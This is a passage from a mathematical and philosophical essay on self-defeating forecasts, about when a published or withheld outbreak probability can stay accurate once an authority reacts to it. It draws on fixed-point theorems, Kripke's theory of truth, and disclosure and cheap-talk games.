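Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, but their actions and beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, like customers who keep expecting 2.5 from shops whose grades average 1.5. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

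Unlike in the outbreak example, the senders' information in the experiment did not depend on what receivers believed. Receivers could therefore have reached an accurate belief, but many did not. The senders could also gain from silence, whereas the outbreak forecaster leaves the bulletin blank only because any published number would become wrong once people reacted to it. The findings of Jin and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about how a health authority would interpret an official forecaster's silence.

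If the authority erred in the same direction, it would read the blank as better news than it is. For example, if it believed the probability of an outbreak was 0.3, it would do nothing, the actual probability would be 0.8, and its belief would be wrong by 0.5. The error could persist as long as the authority kept reading blanks this way, and a forecaster as perceptive as the senders in the experiment would know about it.

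Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism in the absence of repeated feedback. Customers can learn from feedback because a shop's grade stays the same whatever they believe about it, but the authority's belief affects whether an outbreak follows. Suppose its belief is the share of past blank bulletins that were followed by an outbreak. While the share is below one half, the authority does not lock down, outbreaks follow about eight blanks in ten, and the share rises. Once the share reaches one half, the authority locks down, outbreaks follow about two blanks in ten, and the share falls. The share settles near 0.5, with lockdowns after about half of the blanks, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The authority's belief then matches its records, but the probability of an outbreak after each blank is either 0.2 or 0.8, so the belief is wrong by about 0.3 every time.

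## Continuity and why one added report does not secure a fixed point

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the reaction to a forecast is continuous and bounded, so they could use Brouwer's theorem to show that a self-consistent forecast exists without studying how any particular market interprets forecasts. The theorem does not cover a set of reports that includes silence, so whether a self-consistent report exists may depend on what the authority infers from a blank bulletin. Where continuity does guarantee a self-consistent report, that report is a numerical forecast rather than silence.

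### The forecaster's rule as a map

Let T(r) be the report the forecaster's rule recommends after she has issued r and people have reacted, where r is a number from 0 to 1 or ∅ (silence). If T(r) = r, she would issue the same report again, and r is a fixed point of T. For a forecaster who always publishes the true probability, T(p) = g(p) for every number p, and T(∅) = s. Her rule never recommends silence, so her only fixed points are the self-consistent numbers, and allowing ∅ adds no fixed point.

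Brouwer's theorem applies to a continuous map from a set into itself if the set is compact and convex. On a line or in a plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The interval from 0 to 1 meets both conditions. Adding ∅ leaves the set compact but not convex, because no report lies halfway between 0.5 and silence. The points between ∅ and the interval are missing whether one draws ∅ at 2 on the number line or off to one side.

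A simple rule shows what goes wrong without them:

T(p) = ∅ for every number p
T(∅) = 0.5

This map sends every number to silence and silence to a number, so it has no fixed point. It is still continuous. A small change in the number doesn't change the result, and silence is an isolated point, so continuity holds there automatically.

A forecaster could follow this rule for sensible reasons. Suppose she withdraws any number that her own announcement has made wrong, and publishes the current probability whenever the bulletin is blank. Suppose also that the authority takes partial measures after a blank, so that s = 0.5. In the outbreak example every published number is wrong, so she withdraws it. The probability is then 0.5, and she publishes that. This triggers the lockdown, the probability falls to 0.2, and she withdraws the number again. The reaction function g jumps at 0.5, but T has no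 jump, and she still alternates forever between publishing 0.5 and withdrawing it.

Adding more silent reports would not guarantee a fixed point. If a set of reports falls into two pieces with a gap between them, a map that sends every report in each piece to a single report in the other is continuous and has no fixed point. Randomizing between silence and a number would close the gap, but a bulletin that is blank with probability 0.3 is a different report from a blank one.

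### Where the reaction is continuous, a number already works

Suppose that many regional authorities decide about lockdowns instead of one, and that their thresholds run evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The forecaster publishes one national probability p, and the probability of a national outbreak falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in proportion to the share of authorities that lock down. For p between 0.3 and 0.7, that share is (p − 0.3)/0.4, so

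g(p) = 0.8 − 0.6 × (p − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.25 − 1.5p

| Announced p | Share of authorities that lock down | Probability of an outbreak, g(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |

Only the forecast 0.5 comes true. If the authorities acted on their beliefs, 0.5 would also be the only accurate belief after the forecaster stays silent.

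The example depends on the authorities sharing one outbreak. If each region had its own outbreak, a forecast of 0.5 would be right for a region picked at random but wrong for each individual region, because the probability would be 0.2 in regions that locked down and 0.8 in the rest.

Trial and error does not find the number here. A forecaster who starts at 0.45 and keeps announcing the last result goes through 0.575, 0.39, 0.67 and 0.25, and ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2, as if there were only one authority. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if the reaction is weak enough. For a probability scored by squared error, their condition amounts to a slope of less than 1, and the slope here is 1.5. A forecaster who knows g can instead compare g(p) with p at the midpoint of the interval, keep the upper half if g(p) is larger and the lower half if it is smaller,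 and repeat. After ten halvings she is within 0.001 of the answer. This works because she is looking for one number. For models with many parameters, Farina and Perdomo cite a recent proof that finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method, even when the reaction is continuous.

Even after finding the self-consistent forecast, she may also prefer to announce a different number. If the thresholds ran from 0.2 to 0.6 instead, then g(p) = 1.1 − 1.5p in that range, and the self-consistent forecast would be 0.44, with an expected squared error of 0.2464. If she announced 0.4625, a few more authorities would lock down, the probability would fall to about 0.406, and her expected squared error would be 0.2444. Her forecast would be more than five points too high, but she would score better because the outcome would be easier to predict. Oesterheld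 and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost surely not a fixed point. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence), they also find cases where this happens even though the reaction dampens the forecast's influence and has exactly one fixed point.

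### An authority that tosses a coin at its threshold

A single authority can produce a self-consistent probability too, if it has no fixed rule at exactly 0.5. Suppose it locks down above 0.5, does nothing below 0.5, and is indifferent at 0.5, where it tosses a fair coin. The probability of an outbreak after a forecast of 0.5 is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the forecast is self-consistent. A belief of 0.5 after a blank bulletin is also self-consistent, because the authority tosses the same coin.

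Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 covers this case by extending Brouwer's theorem to reactions that assign a set of outcomes to one announcement, provided each set is non-empty and convex and the graph includes its edges. An authority that locks down with probability λ at the threshold produces an outbreak probability of 0.8 − 0.6λ, so varying λ from 0 to 1 gives every value from 0.2 to 0.8. In Simon's drawing, a vertical line now joins the two flat pieces of g, and the diagonal must cross it.

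The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but gives the authority no reason to choose it, and an indifferent authority has none of its own. If it locked down six times in ten at the threshold, the probability would be 0.44, and a forecast of 0.5 would be wrong again. If its threshold were 0.6, it would need to lock down one time in three. An authority bound by a rule to lock down at 0.5 or more isn't indifferent, and one that considered what a lockdown would achieve would rarely be indifferent, since in this example a lockdown always lowers the risk by 0.6.

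The forecast is also right only until the coin lands. After that, the probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, and anyone who knows the decision knows which. The authority that learned from past blanks still did worse, because its belief was already off by about 0.3 before it acted.

The same solution appears in the theory of computation as part of the reflective oracle, an imaginary machine that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even for programs that consult the oracle. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below, and it may randomise only when the two are equal. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such oracles exist.

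*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an example similar to the outbreak. A program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, so the oracle has to answer yes exactly half the time. The oracle's answer corresponds to the authority's judgment that the threshold has been reached, and the program's output corresponds to the outbreak. The oracle's definition requires it to answer yes with the right frequency, but nothing imposes the right frequency on a health authority.

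### The dispute over discrete choices

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's 1954 proof had no right to assume continuous variables, even for elections. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish facts about society, even about what is possible, and he considered the proof redundant because experience already shows that a published election forecast can come true. Simon replied in the journal *Inquiry* in 1982. *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (Aubert, 1984) extended the complaint to the social sciences in general.

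*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), subtitled as a refutation, appeared in the same issue of *Inquiry*. It argues that Simon's use of Brouwer is misplaced and that the real burden of his proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. In 1998 the economist Steven Durlauf, reviewing John Barrow's book *Impossibility*, wrote that Barrow's criticism of Simon missed the point. Barrow (1998) replied in a letter, *In short*, that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

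Barrow is right, strictly speaking, because a voter chooses one candidate or another and a bulletin prints whole percentages, and a continuous curve describes neither exactly. But a miss of half a percentage point matters little to a forecaster, so the useful question is how large the miss can be.

Suppose first that only the published numbers are discrete, because the bulletin uses a grid with spacing d. Let the underlying reaction g be continuous with a slope of at most L, in either direction. By the 1954 theorem there is a p* with g(p*) = p*, though it may not be on the grid. The nearest grid number is at most d/2 away from p*. Moving there changes the announcement by at most d/2 and the outcome by at most L × d/2, so the announcement misses the outcome by at most

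(1 + L)d/2

With the regional authorities' slope of 1.5, rounding the forecast to whole percentages produces a miss of at most 1.25 percentage points. Rounding to tenths can produce a larger miss. When the thresholds run from 0.2 to 0.6, the self-consistent forecast is 0.44, which the bulletin prints as 0.4. The probability is then 0.5, so the forecast misses by 10 percentage points, and the maximum possible is 12.5.

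The people who react are also discrete, and for them the size of the largest jump matters. Suppose there are n equally important authorities with n different thresholds, so that each lockdown lowers the probability of an outbreak by 0.6/n. Either some number is self-consistent, or g jumps across the diagonal at some threshold t. If it jumps, announcing t leads to a probability below t, and announcing a number just below t leads to a probability above that number. The two errors add up to about 0.6/n, so the better announcement misses by at most about 0.3/n. This bound is the familiar 0.3 for one authority, 0.03 for ten, and 0.0003 for a thousand.

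This answers Barrow for large electorates, since a forecast that misses by a few votes in ten thousand is correct for practical purposes. It doesn't help if many people use the same cut-off. A thousand authorities that follow a national guideline of 0.5 all switch at the same point, and g drops by 0.6, just as it does with one authority.

It does not settle the 1982 objection either. The size of L, and whether people's thresholds differ, are facts about how a society reacts to forecasts, and Simon's proof takes them as given. The critics had a point that establishing these facts is most of the work. But the proof can still be correct, because a conditional theorem can be true even when it is hard to find out whether its condition holds.

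### Ranking silence as no information

Some fixed-point theorems require a map to be monotone instead of continuous. A map is monotone if, whenever one input ranks at or above another, its output also ranks at or above the other's output. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) applies one such theorem, proved by Alfred Tarski in 1955, to contracts in which each party commits to a response to the others' actions. If every response is monotone, at least one set of mutually consistent actions exists.

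Published probabilities can be ordered by size, and the theorem then applies to every reaction in which a higher forecast never lowers the probability of the event, however many jumps the reaction has. This is why the bank run has self-consistent forecasts even though depositors react abruptly. To find one, let u be the least upper bound of the numbers p for which g(p) is at least p. For the bank, those numbers run from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.8, so u is 0.8, and g(0.8) is 0.8. The theorem does not apply to the outbreak, because a higher forecast brings on a lockdown and makes an outbreak less likely.

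Silence suggests a different order, by information. Rank ∅ below every number, since it carries no information, and leave the numbers unranked among themselves, since 0.8 is no more informative than 0.2. A map T on this set always has a fixed point if it preserves the order. The proof takes three lines:

1. If T(∅) = ∅, then silence is a fixed point.
2. If not, T(∅) is some number c, and since every number p ranks above ∅, T(p) must rank at or above c.
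3. Only c itself does, so T(p) = c for every p, and in particular T(c) = c.

An order-preserving T is therefore guaranteed a fixed point, but the guarantee is nearly trivial. If T(∅) is a number c, T is constant. The forecaster recommends c whatever she has already published, as she would for tomorrow's weather, and has no need to abstain. Otherwise T(∅) = ∅, which is what we had to show. Any T with T(∅) = ∅ preserves the order, whatever it does with the numbers, because every report ranks at or above silence. So assuming that T preserves the order amounts to assuming that T is constant or that T(∅) = ∅.

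Neither holds for a forecaster who always publishes the true probability of an outbreak. Her T maps ∅ to a number, s, and it maps 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.2. The rule that withdraws every number and replaces every abstention with 0.5 also fails to preserve the order, because its recommendation is less informative after a number than after an abstention.

The order has only two levels, silence and the numbers above it, which is too few for a more interesting result. Adding a top element that stands for "every number at once" would create only one new fixed point, that contradictory report. Heitzig gets a richer order by ranking sets of probabilities according to which contains which.

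### Truth-value gaps and the strengthened liar

Logicians apply the same ranking to a much older puzzle, the sentence "This sentence is false," which is true if it is false and false if it is true. A common remedy is to give the sentence no truth value, and Kripke (1975) made this precise in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*.

Kripke imagines somebody learning the word "true". The learner may call a sentence true exactly when she is willing to assert it. She begins with sentences that do not contain the word, such as "snow is white". Next she can call "snow is white" true. If that sentence appeared in the New York *Daily News* on October 7, 1971, she can then assert that some sentence in that day's paper is true, and so on. Once a sentence has a truth value, it never loses it. Eventually no more sentences gain a truth value, and the result is the smallest fixed point. Kripke calls a sentence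 grounded if it has a truth value there, and paradoxical if it has none in any fixed point. His order, as Fitting describes it in *Modal, Fuzzy, . . . , Vanilla Fixpoint Theories of Truth*, ranks "no value yet" below both true and false, just as ∅ ranks below every number.

Some forecasts behave much like Kripke's sentences:

| Sentence | Truth value across the fixed points | Similar forecast |
|---|---|---|
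| "Snow is white" | the same in all of them | tomorrow's weather |
| "This sentence is true" | true in some, false in others | the bank run, where 0.2 and 0.8 both hold |
| "Either this sentence or its negation is true" | true in some, false in none, missing in the smallest | the regional authorities, where only 0.5 holds |
| "This sentence is false" | missing in all of them | the outbreak with one authority |

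*Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) calls a sentence inevitable if it is true in some fixed points and false in none, or false in some and true in none.

Kripke also argues that you can't always tell from a sentence's wording whether it is paradoxical. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Both remarks are usually harmless. But if Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are half true and half false, and Jones has said nothing else about it, each remark is true if and only if it is false. Similarly, the question "how likely is an outbreak?" can be answered if the authority's threshold is 0.1 but can't if it is 0.5, and the wording of the question doesn't show which threshold applies.

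Gaps work for the ordinary liar because of how Kripke treats negation. If a sentence has no truth value, neither does its negation, so T(∅) = ∅. The outbreak case does not meet this condition, because even when the bulletin is blank, the authority still locks down or doesn't, and the outbreak still has a probability, s.

The closer parallel is what Bas van Fraassen named the strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true", where a sentence that falls in the gap, with no truth value, also counts as not true. If the sentence has no truth value, it is not true, which is what it claims, so it seems to be true after all. Gaifman (1992) points out that gaps resolve the ordinary liar but not this one. We conclude that the sentence is not true, but we seem unable to state that conclusion without repeating the sentence itself.

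The forecaster whose figure of 0.8 is correct only while she withholds it is in a similar position. Kripke describes one language from within another. In the second language he can say that the liar is not true, which nobody can say in the first, and he lists the need for a second language as a possible weakness of his theory. The forecaster's private notebook, which the authority doesn't read, serves the same purpose as Kripke's second language.

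The strengthened liar has a version that uses probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them daily. It considers a sentence that is true if and only if the algorithm gives it a probability below 50% on a certain day. If the algorithm could abstain, we could change the sentence so that it is also true when the algorithm gives no probability. Abstaining would then make the sentence certain to be true, but announcing a probability of 100% would make it false. An authority that leaves restrictions off when the forecaster abstains creates the same problem, with 0.8 in place of 100%.

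*Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) still counts Kripke's account among the most prominent approaches to truth after almost fifty years, and lists several attempts to extend it to deal with the revenge problem. The problem is that each new status logicians introduce for problematic sentences can be used to write another one. If a logician adds "indeterminate" to "neither true nor false", somebody can write "This sentence is false, or neither, or indeterminate". A forecaster who finds that people react to her blank bulletin could similarly print a second kind of blank, with a note explaining why there is no number. But the authority can read the note and still has to decide whether to lock down.

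## Pooling: silence that covers several situations at once

In the cases so far, the authority knew which outbreak it faced, and every belief it could form after a blank bulletin was wrong. It can form a better belief when it knows less. Suppose the forecaster also leaves the bulletin blank in some harmless weeks, when she could have published a correct number. The authority then cannot tell from the blank whether the week is harmless or dangerous, so it must hold the same belief in both. Giving the same report in several situations, so that the audience cannot tell them apart, is called pooling.

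### The averaging condition

An authority has to respond in the same way to situations it cannot tell apart. Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, describe two early models by the economist Roy Radner that impose this as a rule: an agent's actions cannot differ between states of the world that its information does not distinguish. After a blank, then, the authority has one belief q and makes one decision, but the probability of an outbreak still depends on the situation. The belief is accurate if it equals the average of those probabilities over all the forecaster's silences:

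q = w₁g₁(q) + w₂g₂(q) + …

Here g₁ is the reaction function in the first situation and w₁ is the share of silences that come from it, and so on for the others. With only one situation, the condition becomes q = g(q), which has no solution in the outbreak example.

Statisticians hold published forecasts to the same standard, which they call calibration. Perdomo defines a forecaster as calibrated if, for every probability v she announces, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where she announces it.

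Here the authority knows only that the bulletin is blank, so its best estimate is the average over all blanks. The authority that learned from its past blanks and settled on a belief of 0.5 was not justified in using such an average, because it knew each time whether it had locked down and could have used that information to do better.

If q meets the condition, the forecaster could get the same result without abstaining, by printing q in every week she now leaves blank. The authority would hold the same beliefs and act the same way. But in each of those weeks she would be printing a number she knew was wrong, and abstaining lets her avoid making a false statement.

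### Two situations behind one blank

In situation A, a mild strain is circulating, and an outbreak has probability 0.1 without a lockdown and 0.05 with one. Situation B is the outbreak example. In both situations, the authority locks down if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and it cannot tell A from B on its own. The forecaster has a self-consistent forecast of 0.1 in A but none in B.

Let x be the share of blanks that come from B. If the authority does nothing after a blank, outbreaks follow with probability

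0.1 × (1 − x) + 0.8 × x = 0.1 + 0.7x

The probability 0.1 + 0.7x stays below 0.5 as long as x is below 4/7 (about 57%). In that range, an authority that believes this probability does nothing, and its belief is accurate. If the authority locks down, the probability is 0.05 + 0.15x, which never exceeds 0.2, so no belief that leads to a lockdown can be accurate. When x is 4/7 or more, no belief is accurate.

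Suppose B holds in 20 weeks out of 100. The forecaster has to be silent in all 20, and without lockdowns those weeks have 16 outbreaks on average. Each A week without a lockdown has 0.1 outbreaks on average. If she is also silent in m of the A weeks, the outbreak rate across all her silent weeks is (16 + 0.1m)/(20 + m), which is below one half when m is more than 15. So to keep the rate below one half, she has to be silent in more than 15 of the 80 A weeks, or more than 18.75% of them.

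| Share of A weeks left blank | Share of blanks from B | Outbreak probability after a blank, without a lockdown | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 | none |
| 10% | 71% | 0.60 | none |
| 18.75% | 57% | 0.50 | none |
| 25% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The more common B weeks are, the more A weeks the forecaster must leave blank. If B holds in a share b of all weeks, the forecaster must leave blank more than 3b/(4(1 − b)) of the A weeks, which is 32% when b is 0.3 and 75% when b is 0.5. Once b reaches 4/7, even leaving every A week blank isn't enough.

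The authority also has to know roughly how often she is silent in A. If it wrongly assumes that she speaks whenever she can, it takes every blank for B, puts the probability of an outbreak at 0.8 and locks down. If she is in fact silent in half of the A weeks, only one blank in ten precedes an outbreak, so the authority's estimate is 0.7 too high. She can tell the authority how often she withholds a number, but she must not let it work out when. This rules out leaving the first bulletin of each month blank, because the authority would soon learn to ignore those blanks.

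### Speaking whenever a number would hold

Most forecasters would probably follow the simpler rule of publishing whenever some number is self-consistent and otherwise staying silent. This rule did well when silence had a declared meaning and when the test was whether the forecaster would stay silent again.

On the inferred-belief reading, where people must end up with the right probability, the rule fails. The forecaster publishes 0.1 in A, so blanks come only from B and x is 1. An authority that knows the rule therefore infers B from a blank, and once it knows the situation is B, every belief is wrong. Adding more harmless situations does not help, because the forecaster publishes a correct number in each of them.

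The authority need not even know the rule, because its records of past blanks would soon make it suspect that they mean danger.

So in this example, a forecaster who wants her silence to leave people with an accurate belief has to withhold some numbers that would have come true.

### When the leftover situations average out

The rule can survive if blanks come from several situations that have no self-consistent number and that differ in the right way. This is impossible when the authority has only two responses and one threshold. A situation then lacks a self-consistent number exactly when the outbreak probability is at or above the threshold without a lockdown and below it with one. If that is true of every situation in the pool, it is also true of their average, so no belief about the pool is accurate either.

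A third response removes the obstacle. Suppose the authority bans large gatherings when it puts the probability at 0.3 or more, and locks down only at 0.6 or more. Strain C spreads mainly at large gatherings, while strain D spreads mainly at workplaces, where the ban does little.

| Belief | Response | Outbreak probability in C | In D | Half the blanks from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | nothing | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
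| 0.3 up to 0.6 | ban on gatherings | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 or more | lockdown | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Neither C nor D has a self-consistent number, since no probability in either strain's column falls in the range of beliefs that produces it. For the two strains together, 0.45 is self-consistent. The forecaster can therefore publish a number wherever one would be self-consistent and stay silent about C and D. The authority infers a probability of 0.45 from the silence and bans gatherings, and outbreaks follow 45% of the blanks. Silence can cover both strains as long as D accounts for at least 2/7 and less than 5/7 of the blanks. The ban is too weak for D and stronger than C needs, and the two errors offset each other.

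Pooling can also do harm. Suppose the authority again has a single threshold of 0.5, and F is a severe strain with outbreak probability 0.95 without a lockdown and 0.6 with one. In F a forecast of 0.6 triggers the lockdown and is accurate, just as a forecast of 0.1 is accurate in A. If the forecaster stays silent in both situations, and blanks come from A and F equally often, the probability of an outbreak after a blank is 0.525 without a lockdown and 0.325 with one. No belief after a blank is accurate, because a belief of 0.525 would trigger the lockdown and a belief of 0.325 would not. The forecaster could have published a correct number in each situation without doing harm.

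### Disclosure, and how a pool comes apart

Economists call this kind of collapse unravelling. It happened to the shops that could hide their quality grades, until only the worst ones still hid theirs. Duke University (2025), in lecture slides, credits the result to two 1981 articles, written independently by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who earns a commission and holds data about his product. He may conceal any of the data but may not misreport them. After his report, the buyer decides how much to buy. Milgrom looks for an equilibrium that satisfies the averaging condition, meaning that the buyer's conclusion from each report matches the cases in which the salesman would make it.

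The proof is short:

1. The salesman can always reveal everything. So whatever he reports instead must lead the buyer to expect a quality at least as high as the truth would.
2. Across all cases, what the buyer expects must average out to the true quality, because his conclusions match the salesman's behaviour.
3. An expectation that is never too low, and correct on average, can never be too high.

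In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism." The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

The forecaster has no commission, but candour can likewise empty the pool of situations her silence covers. Suppose there are three kinds of week: A (30% of weeks), a middling kind (50%) in which an outbreak has probability 0.3 without a lockdown, and B (20%). She starts out silent every week, then decides to speak only if she has a self-consistent forecast and her silence would leave the authority's belief off by more than 0.1.

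- With a blank every week, the authority believes 0.34. In A that is 0.24 too high, so she starts publishing 0.1 there.
- Blanks now come from the middling weeks and B, and the authority believes 0.44. In a middling week that is 0.14 too high, so she starts publishing 0.3.
- Blanks now come only from B, and no belief is accurate.

In a market, customers draw the right conclusion about the last shop to stay silent, but the last situation in which the forecaster stays silent is B, and nobody can draw the right conclusion about that. The proof also fails at its first step for her, because she has no true number to reveal in B. If she tolerated errors of up to 0.15, she would stop after the first round, and a belief of 0.44 after a blank would be accurate.

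The Duke slides list two conditions for unravelling. The audience must know that the sender always has information, and disclosure must cost nothing. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, but does not pursue the idea.

Missing data could make the forecaster's silence cover both A and B. Suppose laboratory samples are sometimes lost, equally often in A and B, and she leaves the bulletin blank when they are. In A she then withholds nothing she knows. If B holds in 20% of weeks, her silence works when samples are lost in more than 18.75% of weeks. If samples are lost in only 10% of weeks, it works when B holds in fewer than about 12% of weeks.

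Even without samples, she would put the probability at 0.24, the long-run average. If she published 0.24 in all those weeks and no others, the forecast would be right on average, and blanks would again come only from B. Pooling therefore requires her to stay silent when samples are missing, even though she could publish a less precise forecast.

### Silence about everything

In Milgrom's model the salesman cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with "cheap talk" models, in which a sender can say anything at no direct cost and the audience cannot check it. The standard example is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values of what he knows into groups and in effect reports only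 which group contains the true value. Each group is a pool, and the receiver responds to its average.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), informative equilibria can exist when the two sides' preferences agree to some extent, and are impossible in some games where those preferences conflict. But the forecaster would have to pool even if she and the authority wanted exactly the same thing, because in B the authority's response falsifies any number she gives it.

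Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, known as a "babbling equilibrium", according to the same lecture. Its counterpart here is a forecaster who never publishes. When B occurs in 20% of weeks, the authority then believes the probability is 0.24, which is right on average, but it could have worked that out from old records.

Total silence does not always leave the authority with an accurate belief. When B holds in 60% of weeks, outbreaks follow 52% of blanks if the authority does nothing and 14% if it locks down. Babbling is always possible in a cheap-talk game because the receiver can keep his prior belief. That works because his belief doesn't change the facts the sender knows, whereas the authority's belief changes the outbreak risk it is trying to predict.

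Milgrom's game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He dismisses it as unreasonable because no buyer would ignore a precise and truthful report. The same objection applies to an always-silent forecaster. The authority trusts her, so if she printed 0.1 in an A week, it would believe her and be right. The authority's behavior therefore gives her no reason to stay silent. If a hospital director phones in an A week to ask whether to cancel staff leave, she has to withhold a reassuring and correct answer to avoid changing what her other blanks will mean.

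### How much data a correct forecast may use

A forecaster who uses less data can distinguish fewer situations, so she gives the same report in more of them. This matters because, as Jordan found for markets, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

The two-situation example shows how extra data can prevent a forecaster from making a correct prediction. Situation B occurs in 20% of weeks, and a forecaster who knows only that can publish a forecast of 0.24 every week. The authority does nothing, and outbreaks follow in 24% of weeks.

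Now she gets a hospital indicator that rises in 90% of B weeks and 10% of A weeks. Over 100 weeks, it rises in 18 B weeks and 8 A weeks. In those 26 weeks, the probability of an outbreak is 0.58 without a lockdown and 0.15 with one, so no number she could publish is correct, and no belief is accurate if she stays silent. In the other 74 weeks, 0.12 is correct. With the indicator, she no longer has a correct forecast in about a quarter of the weeks, including nearly all the weeks in which the danger is real.

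Using less data doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either. If B holds in 60% of weeks, even a forecaster who ignores all current data has no correct number to give.

Allen and Jordan trace the theory of rational expectations, in which traders also learn from the market price, back to Grunberg and Modigliani. In that theory, an equilibrium is a price at which everyone trades on what they already knew and what they can infer from that price. Allen and Jordan give a simple example with no equilibrium. *Non Implementation of REE Allocations as a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* discusses another, published by David Kreps in 1977, which has neither an equilibrium that reveals the traders' information nor one that hides it.

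These invented prices illustrate the difficulty in Kreps's example. Some traders know whether the state of the world is good or bad. If everyone knew, the price would be 10 in both states. If the other traders did not know, it would be 12 in one state and 8 in the other. When the price is 10 in both states, the uninformed traders learn nothing from it, so it moves to 12 or 8. But either of those prices reveals the state, which returns the price to 10, so neither set of prices is stable. The forecaster who speaks whenever she can has a similar difficulty with blanks. They can leave an accurate belief only if they don't reveal B, but her rule makes them reveal it.

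Such failures may be rare in markets. Allen and Jordan report that if an economy is smooth and meets further conditions on the number of dimensions, fully revealing equilibria exist "generically", meaning in almost every economy of the kind considered. The outbreak example is not smooth, and the failure persists when its probabilities change slightly.

### Audiences that know more

Nothing changes in the hospital example if the forecaster ignores the indicator but the authority can see it. She leaves every bulletin blank, and when the indicator is up, the authority still faces a probability of 0.58 or 0.15, depending on what it does. The belief after silence now depends on what the authority knows, so the averaging condition has to hold separately for each thing it might know. If the authority's indicator is perfect, silence doesn't pool any situations for it.

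This stricter demand has a counterpart for published forecasts, called multicalibration. Perdomo describes it as requiring outcomes to match the forecast within every group on a chosen list as well as overall. If a forecaster is silent every week and B happens in 20% of weeks, the forecaster passes when the list contains only "all weeks" but fails once it includes "weeks with the indicator up".

Passing such tests does not make a forecast useful. An authority that believes 0.24 every week is right on average, but that belief doesn't help it tell an A week from a B week. Perdomo proves that the problem persists under far stricter tests, since a published forecast can match outcomes within every group and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

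In the always-silent example, the authority never locks down, and an average of 24 outbreaks occur every 100 weeks, 16 of them in B. If the forecaster instead published 0.1 in A and a false 0.8 in B, the authority would lock down in the 20 B weeks, and there would be 12 outbreaks. Pooling gives the authority an accurate belief but leads to 12 more outbreaks, all in B.

People in B would be better off if she pooled B with the severe strain F instead of A. After a blank, the authority locks down if the average probability of an outbreak under lockdown is at least 0.5. That probability is 0.2 in B and 0.6 in F, so at least three blanks in four must come from F. The authority's belief is then accurate, and the lockdown reduces the risk in B to 0.2. But if B holds in 20 weeks out of 100, F would have to hold in at least 60 others.

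## Ranges and sets of probabilities as partial abstention

The forecaster can publish a range, such as "between 0.2 and 0.5", or a list, such as "0.2 or 0.8", instead of a single number or a blank bulletin. Either commits her to less than a single number would, but to more than silence. Both are credal sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one opinion and who together represent one person's beliefs. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) requires a credal set to be closed and convex, so a set that contains 0.2 and 0.8 must also contain everything between them. The wider sense suits the outbreak better, because the authority either locks down or doesn't, and no report makes the probability 0.4.

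The widest range, "anything from 0 to 1", and a blank bulletin both leave every probability open, but they are different reports because people can react to them differently. Suppose the law allows a lockdown only in response to a published forecast, and the authority locks down whenever the highest value in the forecast is 0.5 or more. The authority then locks down after "anything from 0 to 1", and the outbreak has probability 0.2, but it can't lock down after a blank bulletin, and the probability is 0.8.

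The two reports can also differ in what the forecaster means by them. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote in 1985, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that somebody may decline to settle on a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Such a person is reporting the state of the evidence. The outbreak forecaster does not lack evidence, since she knows exactly what each report would lead to. If she publishes "0.2 or 0.8", she means that some of the reports open to her would make the probability 0.2 and the others would make it 0.8, not that a committee disagrees.

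### Sets that contain the resulting probability

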